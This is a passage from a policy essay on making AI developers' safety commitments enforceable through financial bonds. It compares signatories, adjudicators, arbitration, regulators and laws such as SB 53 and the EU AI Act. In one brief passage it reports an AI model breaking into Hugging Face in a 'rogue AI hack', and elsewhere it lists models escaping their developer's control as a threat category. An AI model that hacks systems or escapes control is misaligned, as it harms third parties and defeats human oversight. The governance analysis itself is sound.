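If the obligee alone signs the certificate, it can get the money within days. The developer can't delay payment by disputing what "covered" means, and can stop it only by persuading a court that the certificate is fraudulent or, in Singapore, that the call is unconscionable. This in effect makes the obligee the adjudicator. In the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, an obligee that agreed with the Midas Project could have signed on the day it read the system card. Because its reading of OpenAI's framework would have been sincere and fairly strong, a claim of fraud would almost certainly have failed, even if a neutral adjudicator would later have sided with OpenAI.

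An independent evaluator would make a better signatory for a large forfeiture. The evaluator could inspect the logs, hear the developer's reply and then sign or refuse. Most of the argument would then take place before the demand, and the bank would only carry out the result. But the evaluator can be wrong, or can favour whoever pays it, and the bank won't correct either problem. English courts will stop payment for fraud only if the obligee committed the fraud or knew about it, so an innocent obligee could still collect on a certificate that the evaluator had falsified. American courts can stop payment on a materially fraudulent document even if the obligee had no part in the fraud.

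The obligee could also fail to use a valid certificate. A letter of credit is normally irrevocable, so the developer can't cancel it on its own, but that doesn't force the obligee to demand payment.

The parties could also reverse the arrangement and make the developer the signatory. Every three months, one of its officers would have to certify to the bank that all its covered models had the listed safeguards. If no certificate arrived within 14 days of the deadline, the obligee could demand payment. Banks normally look only at the documents people send them, so a missing document is an awkward condition. But ISP98 and URDG 758 both let a bank rely on its own records, so the developer should have to send its certificates to the bank, not the obligee.

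Under this arrangement, the obligee doesn't have to discover a breach if the developer's officers refuse to lie about it. An officer who might personally face a fraud claim could be quite reluctant to sign a false certificate. The arrangement works badly against a developer that is willing to lie, or one that sincerely interprets its promise in its own favor. OpenAI would presumably have been willing to certify that its release of GPT-5.3-Codex complied with its framework. A missing certificate can be an innocent mistake, so the developer should forfeit only $20 million at first, as it would for a late report, and more if it still doesn't send one.

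Each of these certificates leaves the decision to whoever signs it. It may be best to let a missing certificate trigger the small forfeitures, where the only question is whether a document has arrived, and to require an evaluator's certificate for the large ones.

### Paying first and arguing later

Once the obligee has the money, it can leave the developer to sue for its return. How much this adds to deterrence depends on what happens next. Suppose the obligee signs alone, the developer always sues to get its money back, and the lawsuit takes two years. Going without $2 billion for that long might cost the developer $400 million.

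After a real breach, the obligee calls the bond in 56% of cases, because the evidence has an 80% chance of reaching it and there is a 70% chance that it doesn't waive its claim. The wording, the adjudicator and the court now matter only in the developer's lawsuit to recover the money. With the probabilities for the redrafted promise, the obligee keeps the money in about 65% of the cases where it calls the bond. The final chance of forfeiture is therefore 36%, the same as when the dispute was decided before payment. The difference is that in another 20% of real breaches the developer wins its money back but has lost $400 million by waiting, which adds about $79 million to the expected penalty.

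An honest developer also has to wait for its money after a false call. If the obligee makes false calls in 15% of cases and a third of them are upheld in the lawsuit, the chance of a false forfeiture is still 5%. The other two-thirds, which the developer gets reversed, add $40 million to its expected costs. Paying first therefore raises the largest breach that the bond deters from $626 million to about $665 million, but raises an honest developer's expected loss from $100 million to $140 million. If false calls that were later reversed occurred in more than about 20% of cases, paying first would weaken the bond's deterrent effect.

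On these invented numbers, that is a fairly poor bargain. Paying first is more valuable if the developer could otherwise drag out the case until the evidence disappeared, the obligee gave up or the developer ran out of money. It is also more valuable to a building owner, who may need the money to hire another builder, than to the obligee of a safety bond, who usually has no urgent use for it.

Some safeguards can reduce the harm from false calls. The certificate above already requires a description of the breach, which gives the developer something specific to disprove. URDG 758 requires a statement of this kind unless the guarantee excludes it. Ten days' notice lets the developer point out an obvious mistake, although it also gives its lawyers time to seek an injunction. A cap on what the obligee can call without the evaluator's signature would help more. With a $300 million cap, a two-year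 wait after such a call would cost the developer about $60 million instead of $400 million.

The contract should also require the obligee to repay the money if a later ruling goes against it. The duty should be explicit because an English case in Fayers (2007), *2007 LC Case Summaries*, dealt partly with whether it exists when the contract doesn't state it. The contract in *CKR* required the owner to return any excess within 90 days of the project's final maintenance certificate, but without interest. A safety bond shouldn't exclude interest, since two years of interest at 5% on $2 billion would be about $205 million.

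A promise of repayment is worth little if the obligee has already spent the money or given it to charity. The bank could instead pay the $2 billion into escrow, where it would earn interest until an adjudicator ruled. The developer would still lose the use of its money immediately, so it would have no reason to stall, and the obligee would have less to gain from a false call.

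## Would arbitrators or technical experts decide better than a court?

If the disputed $2 billion stays in escrow until an adjudicator rules, the wait could be a month or several years, depending largely on the kind of adjudicator the parties chose. They could leave the dispute to a court or agree on arbitration, in which private judges hear both sides and make an award that binds them much as a court judgment would. They could also agree on expert determination, in which a specialist gives a binding answer to a set question, such as what a company's shares are worth. Or they could use a dispute board, as large building projects often do, in which one or three people follow the work from the start and so already know it when a dispute arises.

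The table compares the four, mostly as they work under English law.

| | Court | Arbitration | Expert determination | Dispute board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to a decision | 12 to 18 months for most trials in a specialist court, or weeks if urgent | Often one to two years, less on a fast track | Usually weeks or a few months | 84 days under a widely used international building contract |
| Technical skill | A judge, with help from expert witnesses | Whatever the parties look for | The main reason to use it | Whatever the parties look for, and it grows during the project |
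| Secrecy | Mostly public | Usually private | Private | Private |
| Power to obtain documents | Strong | Good against the parties, but needs a court's help against outsiders | Only what the contract gives | Only what the contract gives |
| Appeal | On law, and sometimes on facts | Very limited | Almost none | A fresh hearing before arbitrators or a court |
| Enforcement abroad | Depends on treaties | Good | The winner must sue on the contract | The winner usually needs an arbitration award first |

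The figure of 12 to 18 months for the court comes from the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Annual Report of the Technology and Construction Court 2024* (2026). The court hears building and computer disputes. In the year to September 2025, its London branch listed 102 trials, and the parties settled all but 15.

Judges can handle technical evidence. In 2025 the same court decided a dispute between IBM and the software company LzLabs that involved confidential source code. Judges can also decide cases quickly. Laster ruled on the reliability of Akorn's drug data a little over five months after Akorn sued.

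Arbitration's biggest advantage is that its awards can be enforced abroad under a 1958 treaty, the New York Convention, which more than 170 countries have joined. Their courts must enforce an award made in another member country unless the loser proves one of a few defects. For example, the loser can prove that it never validly agreed to arbitrate, that it had no fair chance to present its case, or that the arbitrators decided something outside their remit. A court can also refuse if enforcement would violate its country's public policy, but not because the arbitrators got the facts or the law wrong.

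This treaty matters less for a safety bond than for most contracts, because a bank or escrow agent already holds the money and will pay on the adjudicator's decision. It becomes important if the developer has to refill the bond, or if an obligee in another country has to return money.

Arbitration awards are also hard to overturn in the country where they were made. According to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *The Commercial Court Report 2024–2025* (2026), London's Commercial Court received 73 appeals on points of law that year, 48 complaints of serious irregularity and 21 challenges to arbitrators' jurisdiction, and few such applications succeed. The parties can agree in advance to give up the right to appeal on points of law.

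### The right question and the wrong answer

English courts interfere even less with an expert's decision. In *Jones v Sherwood Computer Services* (1992), the price of a company depended on its sales, and the contract made an outside accountant's figure final and binding. The sellers thought the accountants had left out some sales. The Court of Appeal refused to reopen the figure because the accountants had done what the contract asked of them. The parties aren't bound if an expert departs from the instructions, for example by valuing the wrong company's shares, but they are bound by a valuation of the right shares even if the expert made a mistake in it.

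In *Veba Oil v Petrotrade* (2001), a contract for a cargo of gasoil named the method for measuring its density. The inspector used a more modern method, and the Court of Appeal held that the result wasn't binding, although the change made little practical difference. A tester who replaced an outdated Cyber Test with a better one could therefore void the finding. The redrafted promise lets the tester choose a replacement, but only once the test has stopped being a useful measure, and a developer facing forfeiture would argue that the old test was still useful.

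A court also makes the final decision about which questions the expert can decide. In *Barclays Bank v Nylon Capital* (2011), the Court of Appeal declined to read an expert clause as broadly as courts read arbitration clauses. If a contract had referred the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute to an expert in hacking, OpenAI could have asked a court to decide first whether the expert had authority to interpret the disputed table. An expert in hacking also has no special skill at interpreting it.

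Expert determination suits narrow facts, such as a test score or the number of days a model ran. It's a risky way to decide an entire $2 billion dispute, because the expert may not have to hold a hearing or give reasons, and a court won't correct an ordinary mistake.

### Twenty-eight days

UK construction adjudication is the closest working model of a fast technical forum whose mistakes can still be corrected. Section 108 of the Housing Grants, Construction and Regeneration Act 1996 lets either party to a building contract start an adjudication at any time. The timetable aims to get the dispute to an adjudicator within seven days. The adjudicator then has 28 days to decide, plus up to 14 more if the party that brought the claim agrees. The decision binds both sides until a court, an arbitrator or a settlement finally resolves the dispute. If a contract leaves these terms out, *The Scheme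 for Construction Contracts (England and Wales) Regulations 1998* supplies them, so a powerful client can't avoid adjudication by omitting them.

Courts usually enforce an adjudicator's decision even if it's wrong. In *Bouygues v Dahl-Jensen* (2000), an adjudicator mistakenly awarded a subcontractor about £208,000 when it owed the other side about £141,000. The Court of Appeal held that the decision was valid because the adjudicator had answered the right question, but it delayed the payment because the subcontractor was insolvent. Judges sometimes make a limited exception for obvious errors. In *ISG Retail v FK Construction*, a recent Liverpool case, the judge was willing to take account of an adjudicator's "incontrovertible error" of using the wrong sum in a calculation.

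In *2024 Construction Adjudication in the United Kingdom*, Nazzini and Godhe (2024) counted a record 2,264 referrals to adjudication in the year to April 2024. They also surveyed 166 people who work in the field. About 16% said cases typically took the standard 28 days, 48% said 29 to 42 days, and 32% said longer. Just over half said none of their adjudicated disputes had gone on to court or arbitration that year.

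Many of the respondents earn a living from adjudication, which may incline them to think well of it, but the court record is also good. Between October 2011 and the 2024 survey, the Technology and Construction Court gave 219 reported judgments on enforcing adjudicators' decisions, or roughly 17 a year. It enforced 77% of the decisions in full. The most successful objection was that the adjudicator lacked jurisdiction, which defeated 15% of the decisions, while unfair procedure defeated 10%. An earlier report in the same series called the system "robust and resilient" but noted concerns about bias, according to India Education Diary's *New report provides snapshot of UK’s construction adjudication infrastructure*.

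A safety bond could copy the basic arrangement. The $2 billion would go into escrow when the obligee called the bond, an adjudicator would rule within six weeks, and the loser could take the dispute to arbitration afterwards. Two years without the money would cost a developer $400 million by the earlier estimate, while six weeks would cost about $23 million. A false call that the adjudicator quickly rejected would therefore do much less harm.

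Adjudication would probably go less smoothly with AI, for two reasons. The most common building claim in the survey was for £125,000 to £500,000, and a party that loses $2 billion is much more likely to keep contesting the decision. Also, both sides in a building dispute often have many of the same invoices and letters, whereas an AI developer holds nearly all the evidence about its models. The 28 days should therefore start only once the developer has handed over its logs, and it should face a penalty if it delays.

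### Committees that trade what they judge

In the market for credit default swaps, the adjudicators have money at stake. A swap pays its buyer if a named company or government suffers a "credit event", such as a missed debt payment. Since 2009, five regional Determinations Committees have decided whether these events have occurred, and their decisions bind everyone who trades on standard terms. Most of the voting members are banks and funds that trade the swaps.

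The law firm Linklaters reviewed the committees for ISDA, the derivatives industry's trade association. *Function, Governance and Membership of the Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees* (2024) reports that each committee has room for ten dealers and five other investors, but most had only nine and three. The most important decisions need 80% of the votes. The Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees' *Amendment to Section 4 (External Review)* (2020) includes whether a credit event has occurred among these decisions. If a vote falls short, three independent people hear arguments from each side and decide, which had happened only four times.

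The committees are fast. They handled 142 questions over five years, answering about 20% within a week and 57% within 30 days. Most people the reviewers consulted thought the answers were generally right, but nine of the organizations consulted were committee members, and ISDA had asked Linklaters not to review the decisions.

The voters are usually lawyers, not traders, but the rules let them know how much their firm stands to gain or lose and don't stop traders from lobbying them. Every member firm must vote, even if it has a conflict of interest, unless the question is about that firm or an affiliate. Many members set themselves stricter standards, though outsiders can't check. One regulator pointed out that the banks that submitted figures for LIBOR, an interest-rate benchmark, also had conflict policies, which hadn't prevented manipulation.

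### A default made to order

In 2018 the committees did not have to rule on one of their market's most controversial trades. GSO, an arm of the investment firm Blackstone, had bought swaps that would pay if the American homebuilder Hovnanian defaulted. GSO offered Hovnanian cheap financing, and in return Hovnanian agreed to skip a $1.04 million interest payment on notes that its subsidiary would hold, as the law firm Kramer Levin explains. The minimum for a credit event was $1 million. The fund Solus, which had sold swaps on Hovnanian, sued, but a federal court declined to block the plan, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

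In March somebody asked the committees for a general ruling on the clause at issue. An objector argued that this was a live dispute between two traders and that the committees shouldn't decide it in the abstract (Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees, 2018). The committees rejected the question two days after it arrived, according to their record. In April staff at the US derivatives regulator warned that "manufactured" credit events could undermine the market's premise that companies try to avoid default (CFTC, 2018). Hovnanian missed the payment in May, but GSO and Solus settled at the end of the month and Hovnanian then paid, according to Bloomberg's *Blackstone, Solus Settle Fight Over Hovnanian CDS Trade* (2018).

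Bloomberg reports that Goldman Sachs had also sold swaps on Hovnanian, though it got rid of most of them that month. A later record of votes, the Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees' *Determinations Committee Decision*, lists Goldman as a voting member. A ruling in 2018 could have raised awkward questions about whether voters had a financial stake in the result.

The eventual remedy was a better trigger, described by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, under which a missed payment counts only if it results from, or leads to, a decline in the company's finances. ISDA published the final version in July 2019 (Jones Day, 2019). The fifth term of the redrafted cyber promise, which covers steps taken mainly to avoid the bond, similarly guards against manipulation.

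A panel for a safety bond should be more willing to rule in advance than the committees were. If a developer isn't sure whether its promise covers a coding model, everybody gains from an answer before the release. The objection about missing facts is partly right, but the developer can supply the facts, and the ruling can lapse if they turn out to be wrong.

### Moving the traders out

The 2024 review suggested adding independent members, perhaps retired judges, or letting the committees send hard questions to an independent panel. It recommended three independents so that they could block a decision by voting together. But 12 trading firms would still have exactly 80% of the votes, which is enough to pass a decision. The three independents could block it only if they gained a fourth vote or a firm was absent.

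In a consultation later that year, market participants broadly supported having up to three independent members and a separate governance body (ISDA, 2024). A new Governance Committee took over the rules in July 2025 (Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees, 2025), but it has no part in individual decisions (Ashurst, *ISDA Publishes Charter for CDDC Governance Committee*). In June 2026, ISDA and the new committee chose S&P Global to run the process and described a plan to move to decision-makers who don't trade in the market (Mondo Visione, *ISDA And The Credit Derivatives Governance Committee Select S&P Global*, 2026).

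After 17 years, an industry that had good reasons to want expert traders as its judges is planning to replace them. AI developers will probably make the same case for judging one another, since their staff understand frontier models best. But they are also rivals, and each may later need a favorable ruling on its own bond.

### Was it a suit?

Some prediction markets leave disputes to a much larger group with even fewer controls. On Polymarket, where people bet on future events, a separate system called UMA settles contested results. Someone proposes an answer and puts down a deposit. If the answer remains in dispute, holders of UMA's digital token vote on it. Each token carries one vote, and holders who vote with the minority lose a little of their stake.

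In 2025 people traded more than $200 million on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit before July. In late June he went to a NATO summit in a black jacket and matching trousers. Several news outlets called the outfit a suit, but the token holders decided he hadn't worn one. Bettors accused large token holders of voting for whichever answer paid them.

The outfit was a borderline case, and any decision would have disappointed someone. But a judge or arbitrator would have had to disclose a bet on the result and would normally have explained what "suit" meant, while token holders did not have to do either. The penalty for voting with the minority also gives token holders a reason to vote as they expect others to, even if that answer is wrong.

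A vote using tokens that anyone can buy would be a bad way to decide a $2 billion forfeiture. If the tokens usually used to vote were worth $50 million in total, a developer could buy slightly more than that, vote to save its bond and then sell the tokens. Even if they became worthless, the developer would have spent about $50 million to keep $2 billion.

### Experts go out of date

The Windfall Clause is a proposed promise by an AI developer to share its profits if they ever become extraordinarily large. Bridge's *New Sequence—Towards a worldwide, watertight Windfall Clause* introduces a series of posts on whether the clause would hold up in law. The analysis of remedies under English law, which Bridge wrote as a law student, considers what would happen if a developer broke the promise before the profits arrived. A court would have to estimate the chance of a windfall. Until one happened,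 judges might find it absurd that one company could soon control more than 1% of the world's output, and so award almost nothing.

Bridge therefore recommends leaving the estimate to a panel of experts in AI, economics and law, partly because courts rarely set such decisions aside. But he sees several problems. The developer would push for experts who were skeptical about AI, so the panel's estimates could be too low. Experts disagree so widely that the award might depend mostly on who was on the panel. It's also hard to know today which experts will still be well calibrated when the dispute arises, meaning that the probabilities they give match how often things happen. A developer that knew more than the panel could also break its promise whenever the panel was underestimating the developer's progress.

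A safety bond avoids some of this because the contract fixes the sum in advance, so the adjudicator doesn't have to forecast anyone's profits. Most of the redrafted cyber promise also concerns past events, such as whether a model ran without a safeguard. Calibration matters much more if the trigger is an expert opinion that a model could carry out a cyberattack alone. In that case, an expert who formed a view of AI two years earlier could be a worse judge than a generalist who had just heard both sides.

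A developer could weaken the bond's deterrent effect by getting skeptics onto the panel. Suppose three members vote independently, and each has an 80% chance of recognizing a real breach. A majority will then find the breach about 90% of the time, the same figure used for the redrafted promise. If one member is a skeptic with only a 40% chance of recognizing it, the majority's chance falls to about 77%. The bond then deters breaches worth up to about $519 million, barely enough to cover the $500 million breach in the running example. With two skeptics, it deters only breaches worth up to $339 million.

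Requiring a unanimous vote would be worse still. Three good members would all agree on a real breach only 51% of the time. Even if unanimity eliminated false forfeitures, the bond would deter breaches worth no more than about $413 million. An 80% rule, like the one the Determinations Committees use, would also require all three votes on a panel of three, because two votes are only 67%.

### A panel for the cyber promise

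The parties could appoint a standing board of three when they sign the bond. A retired judge with contract experience would make a good chair, since many disputes will be about what words mean. The other two members could be a security researcher and someone who has tested AI models. An outside body should choose all three, after letting each side strike a couple of names from its list. UK construction has appointing bodies like this, and ten of them took part in Nazzini and Godhe's survey. If each side chose its own member instead, the developer would pick someone skeptical of claims that it had broken the commitment.

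Independent members may be hard to find, because many people who understand frontier models have worked for a developer or own shares in one. The board therefore needs several reserve members. Short, overlapping terms would help keep its knowledge current. The appointing body could also ask candidates to predict the results of upcoming model tests, and favor those who predict accurately.

The contract then has to give somebody standing, the right to bring a claim. If only the obligee has standing, any breach the obligee ignores goes unpunished. If anyone can bring a claim, the board may receive more complaints than it can handle, and more claims against honest developers will mean more false forfeitures. English law lets a contract give enforcement rights to named outsiders or to a defined group. American courts are often reluctant to let members of the public enforce a contract merely because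 it would benefit them, so the bond should state who can enforce it.

One compromise is to let only the obligee and perhaps four named independent organizations file claims. The chair would have seven days to dismiss a claim that had no real evidence behind it. Nobody with a stake in the answer should make that decision. In credit derivatives, a question now goes before a Determinations Committee only if at least one voting member agrees to take it. Draft rules from March 2026 would make the committees automatically accept many questions about widely traded names (Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees' *Proposed Amendments to the ISDA Credit Derivatives Determinations Committee Rules* (2026)).

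The usual secrecy of arbitration would do damage here. Two merchants may reasonably want to keep a dispute private, but a developer makes a safety promise to win the public's trust. If the board found a breach in private, people would go on relying on a broken promise, and the developer's reputation would suffer less than it should. A secret ruling in the developer's favor wouldn't clear its name. Later boards and other developers would also learn nothing from a private decision about what "adequate safeguards" meant.

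The bond should therefore require the board to publish its decision and reasons, including any dissent, within a few days. The draft rules for the Determinations Committees would have them try to publish fuller reasons, but would include dissenting views only if the voting members unanimously agreed to this, which seems too cautious. Some facts have to stay secret, such as an unpatched flaw in the developer's network or the questions in the Cyber Test. After hearing the developer, the board should decide what to remove, but it should never remove the grade of the breach or the amount forfeited.

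## Should a regulator decide?

A private board can see the developer's logs only because the developer agreed to this in the contract, and it can't compel a cloud company or a former employee to provide evidence. A public authority usually has broader powers. California's attorney general, for example, can subpoena documents and witnesses before filing a lawsuit. An agency also tends to outlast private evaluators, so there is less need to name a successor in the contract. Neither the developer nor the obligee can dismiss it for an unwelcome decision. It is accountable, at least indirectly, to the people a safety commitment is supposed to protect, who have no say in choosing a private board.

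The main disadvantage of a regulator is that it can choose not to act. An arbitrator who takes a case has to decide it, but an agency can decline to pursue a strong case because it is short of staff or doesn't want to fight a large employer. American courts rarely interfere with that choice. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court refused to make the Food and Drug Administration act against drugs used in lethal injections, and held that courts should normally presume they can't review an agency's decision not to enforce.

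If a regulator fails to pursue a breach, the bond is not forfeited, just as if the forfeiture had been waived. The figures for the redrafted cyber promise include a 70% chance that nobody waives the forfeiture. If only a regulator could call the $2 billion bond, the share of provable breaches that it pursued would replace that 70%. It would have to pursue at least 58% of them to deter the $500 million breach. If its subpoenas raised the chance that evidence reaches the adjudicator from 0.8 to 0.95, pursuing 49% would be enough. Subpoenas can therefore make up for some inaction, but a regulator that pursued only one in three provable breaches would still not deter this one.

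Political pressure can cause both kinds of error. The US government has actively opposed state attempts to regulate frontier AI, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, and a state official under that pressure may let a breach pass. Officials willing to retaliate against a developer could also call its bond even though it had kept its promise. The Defense Department labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk to national security, and a federal judge ruled that this was retaliation for the company's public criticism during contract negotiations, as Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'* reports.

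Regulators may also lack expertise. Developers report serious incidents to the Office of Emergency Services in California and the Department of Financial Services in New York, and Illinois has put its emergency management agency in charge of its law, according to the accounting firm KPMG. These agencies' expertise is in disasters and finance. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's law, accepts that companies hold much of the relevant technical knowledge and urges the state to strengthen its ability to evaluate. Experts may also be hard to keep in government. One of the report's contributors has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, but another has gone to Anthropic and an adviser has gone to OpenAI.

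### Laws that hold developers to their own promises

California's SB 53 comes closest to making a safety framework enforceable. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must write, publish and comply with a framework, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) considers this kind of mandated transparency the right starting point, because the technology changes too fast for detailed rules. The European Union's AI Act instead sets the main duties itself.

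| Law | Who finds the breach | Test | Maximum penalty | Enforceable since |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | A court, if the attorney general sues | Whether the developer followed its own framework, made the required reports and avoided materially false statements | $1 million per violation | January 1, 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | A court, if the attorney general sues | Much the same as California's | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | From January 1, 2027 |
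| Illinois, SB 315 | A court, if the attorney general sues | Much the same, with a yearly outside audit from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | From January 1, 2027 |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission, through its AI Office | Whether the developer met the act's duties, such as assessing and reducing systemic risks | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | August 2, 2026 |

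Under SB 53, a developer isn't liable for a false statement about its compliance if the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. The law has no such exception for failing to comply with the framework. In the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, a court that agreed with OpenAI's critics could therefore penalize the company for missing safeguards even if OpenAI had sincerely misread its own table. Sincerity would presumably still affect the size of the penalty, which depends on the severity of the violation.

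The law's definition of a reportable incident is much narrower. It covers some thefts of model weights and losses of control, but only if someone is hurt or killed. It also covers harm from a "catastrophic risk" (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident). When OpenAI's model broke into Hugging Face, the state said the incident didn't meet the reporting threshold (Pho, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, 2026). California later sued OpenAI anyway, alleging that it had misled and endangered the public (California Attorney General's Office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026).

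If the attorney general alone could call a bond, the public would find it hard to tell whether breaches were being ignored. For decent security reasons, California exempts incident reports and developers' assessments of their internal use from its public records law, and will publish only anonymized summaries.

The Commission has stronger powers than the American states. It can demand documents, test a model itself or with outside experts, and order a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. It can fine a developer only for an intentional or negligent violation, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, lower or raise the fine. A developer that signs the EU's code of practice promises to write and follow a safety framework, and the Commission considers such commitments when it sets a fine.

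### What the fines can deter

The state penalties are too small to deter the breach in the running example, which gains the developer $500 million. SB 53 doesn't define what counts as one violation, but even if a court counted each of the 150 days of the long lapse separately, it could order at most $150 million. New York's higher rate for repeat violations would bring the total to $448 million, which still isn't enough even if the developer were certain to pay.

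The EU's fine could be large enough to deter a breach, depending on the developer's revenue. Suppose the developer had a 36% chance of paying after a breach and a 5% chance after complying, as with the redrafted promise and its 30% risk of a waiver. Deterring the breach would then take a penalty of about $1.6 billion, which is $500 million divided by the 0.31 difference between those chances. A fine of 3% of worldwide revenue would reach that amount only if the developer's revenue were at least about $53 billion.

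American legislators had considered larger sums. SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, at one stage allowed penalties of up to 10% of a model's training cost, excluding labor, and 30% for later violations. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that SB 53 emerged the next year after the industry had lobbied to weaken it. In New York, the first version of the RAISE Act set penalties of $10 million and $30 million. Amendments cut both by 90%, according to AI Law Wiki. New York's governor had made changes a condition of approving the bill, according to the privacy association IAPP.

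The lower penalties may be easier to impose, for the reasons Andreoni gave. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026), New York let its regulators write detailed rules, whereas California's agencies can only recommend changes to SB 53's definitions. That could help New York keep its law up to date. Illinois's audit requirement, the first of its kind in the country according to the law firm Latham & Watkins, could give its attorney general evidence that those in New York and California lack.

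### Could an attorney general prove it?

In *The Pros and Cons of California's Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law*, the law professor Gabriel Weil (2024) doubted that an attorney general could prove some of the most important breaches. SB 1047 would have required a safety plan that "provides reasonable assurance" against critical harm. Nobody knows how to make frontier AI reliably safe, so after a disaster the developer could ask what better plan had been available. If nobody had thought of one, the attorney general would struggle to show that the developer's plan was inadequate.

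Weil proposed strict liability, under which developers would pay for the harm their systems cause even if no one could prove they had been careless. He also wanted punitive damages for lesser harms that suggested a catastrophe had been likely, since a company can't pay for a catastrophe that bankrupts it. This avoids the problem of proof by dropping the question of whether the developer kept a promise, but a safety bond requires an answer to that question.

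SB 53 partly avoids Weil's objection because a court can compare what a developer did with what it wrote. If the developer promised a red-team exercise in its framework and didn't run one, the attorney general doesn't have to prove that the exercise would have prevented anything. The objection still applies if the developer promised only "appropriate" precautions, as OpenAI often does in its *Frontier Governance Framework*. A developer that wants to avoid penalties has a reason to prefer such wording, and SB 53 gives the attorney general no power to reject it. The obligee of a bond, by contrast, can refuse to sign until the promise lists specific safeguards.

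### Federal power

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can already investigate broken safety promises under its general power over unfair and deceptive business practices. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Axios reported later that month that the agency had demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives.

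These inquiries show how much a public authority can demand without anyone's consent, but an inquiry doesn't establish that a company did anything wrong. The FTC would also have to show that a company had misled consumers or treated them unfairly, which isn't quite the same as showing that it broke its framework. The agency usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement, but it can obtain an order and then seek penalties of more than $50,000 for each violation of that order. President Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners in March 2025, so the agency isn't safe from political pressure either.

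Anthropic has proposed that a court, rather than a regulator, decide whether to block a model, in a draft bill that Politico published in October 2026. Outside evaluators would assess the most powerful models every 180 days. To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court in Washington, which could suspend the model for an initial 45 days, as Rijo (2026) reported in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*. The draft leaves the size of its financial penalties blank.

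The court could act only against a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control. No other agency or official could suspend a model (Stanciuc, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026). The judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode objected that the draft doesn't tell the judge to consider the harm from not blocking it (Hashim, *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, 2026).

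Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the power to stop a model needs safeguards against abuse, but agreed that the bar for using it mustn't be so high that nobody ever does. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the reply in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* and argues that the government should be able to block a model first and argue afterwards, because some mistakes with frontier AI can't be undone.

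Mowshowitz seems right about blocking, but his argument is weaker for a bond. A court can return $2 billion with interest but can't reverse a disaster, so it is reasonable to require more proof for a forfeiture than for a short suspension, provided the money is already in escrow. The draft bill's one-sided list of harms would be a mistake for both blocking and forfeiture. A judge who must consider the developer's losses, but not the consequences of leaving a broken commitment unpenalized, will probably order too few forfeitures.

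### When governments judged each other

The EU's Stability and Growth Pact is the clearest record of what happens when politicians decide whether their peers should forfeit a deposit. Countries adopting the euro worried that one of them would borrow too much and leave the others with the consequences. In the pact, they agreed in 1997 that each government would keep its yearly deficit below 3% of GDP except in unusual circumstances. Germany was the pact's leading advocate.

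Under the procedure, the European Commission would report a breach, and the countries' finance ministers would vote on whether the deficit was excessive. If it was, they told the country to correct it, and gave it formal notice if it didn't. If that failed too, they could require a deposit that earned no interest. The deposit started at 0.2% of GDP plus a tenth of the amount by which the deficit exceeded the limit. A country with a 4% deficit would deposit 0.3% of its GDP, or roughly €6.5 billion for Germany at the time. If the country hadn't corrected the deficit two years later, the deposit would normally become a fine.

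By November 2003, Germany and France were heading for a third year of deficits above 3% of GDP. The Commission asked the ministers to give them formal notice, the last step before a deposit. Only euro countries could vote, and neither Germany nor France could vote on its own case, but each could vote on the other's. Each notice needed two-thirds of the weighted votes. In Germany's case, France and Italy held exactly a third between them, so they needed only one small ally to block it. The Commission didn't get the votes, and the ministers instead agreed to put both procedures on hold.

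The Commission took the ministers to the EU's Court of Justice. In *Commission v Council* (2004), the Court annulled the decision to suspend the procedures because the rules contained no such step. But it also held that the Commission couldn't challenge the ministers' failure to adopt the notices. The ministers could lawfully let Germany and France off by not reaching a majority, as long as they didn't write down an alternative.

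In 2011, after the euro crisis began, the EU reversed the voting rule for many of these penalties. A fine that the Commission recommended would take effect unless a qualified majority of ministers voted against it within ten days. A country therefore needed many allies to escape a fine, instead of a few.

The new rule got its main test in 2016. The ministers found that Spain and Portugal hadn't taken effective action on their deficits, which exposed them to fines of up to 0.2% of GDP, or about €2.2 billion for Spain and €360 million for Portugal. Both governments asked for leniency and had some good arguments, since they had made painful reforms and a fine would have increased their deficits. The Commission recommended fines of zero, and the ministers agreed. The reform had made it hard for ministers to block a fine, but the Commission could still decline to propose one. Its president, Jean-Claude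 Juncker, had said a few months earlier that it gave France so much leeway on its budget "because it is France".

No country has ever paid a fine for an excessive deficit, so the threat of losing money can't have been very convincing. The pact may still have had an effect, because governments may have cut their deficits to avoid the embarrassment of the procedure, which every euro country had left by 2019.

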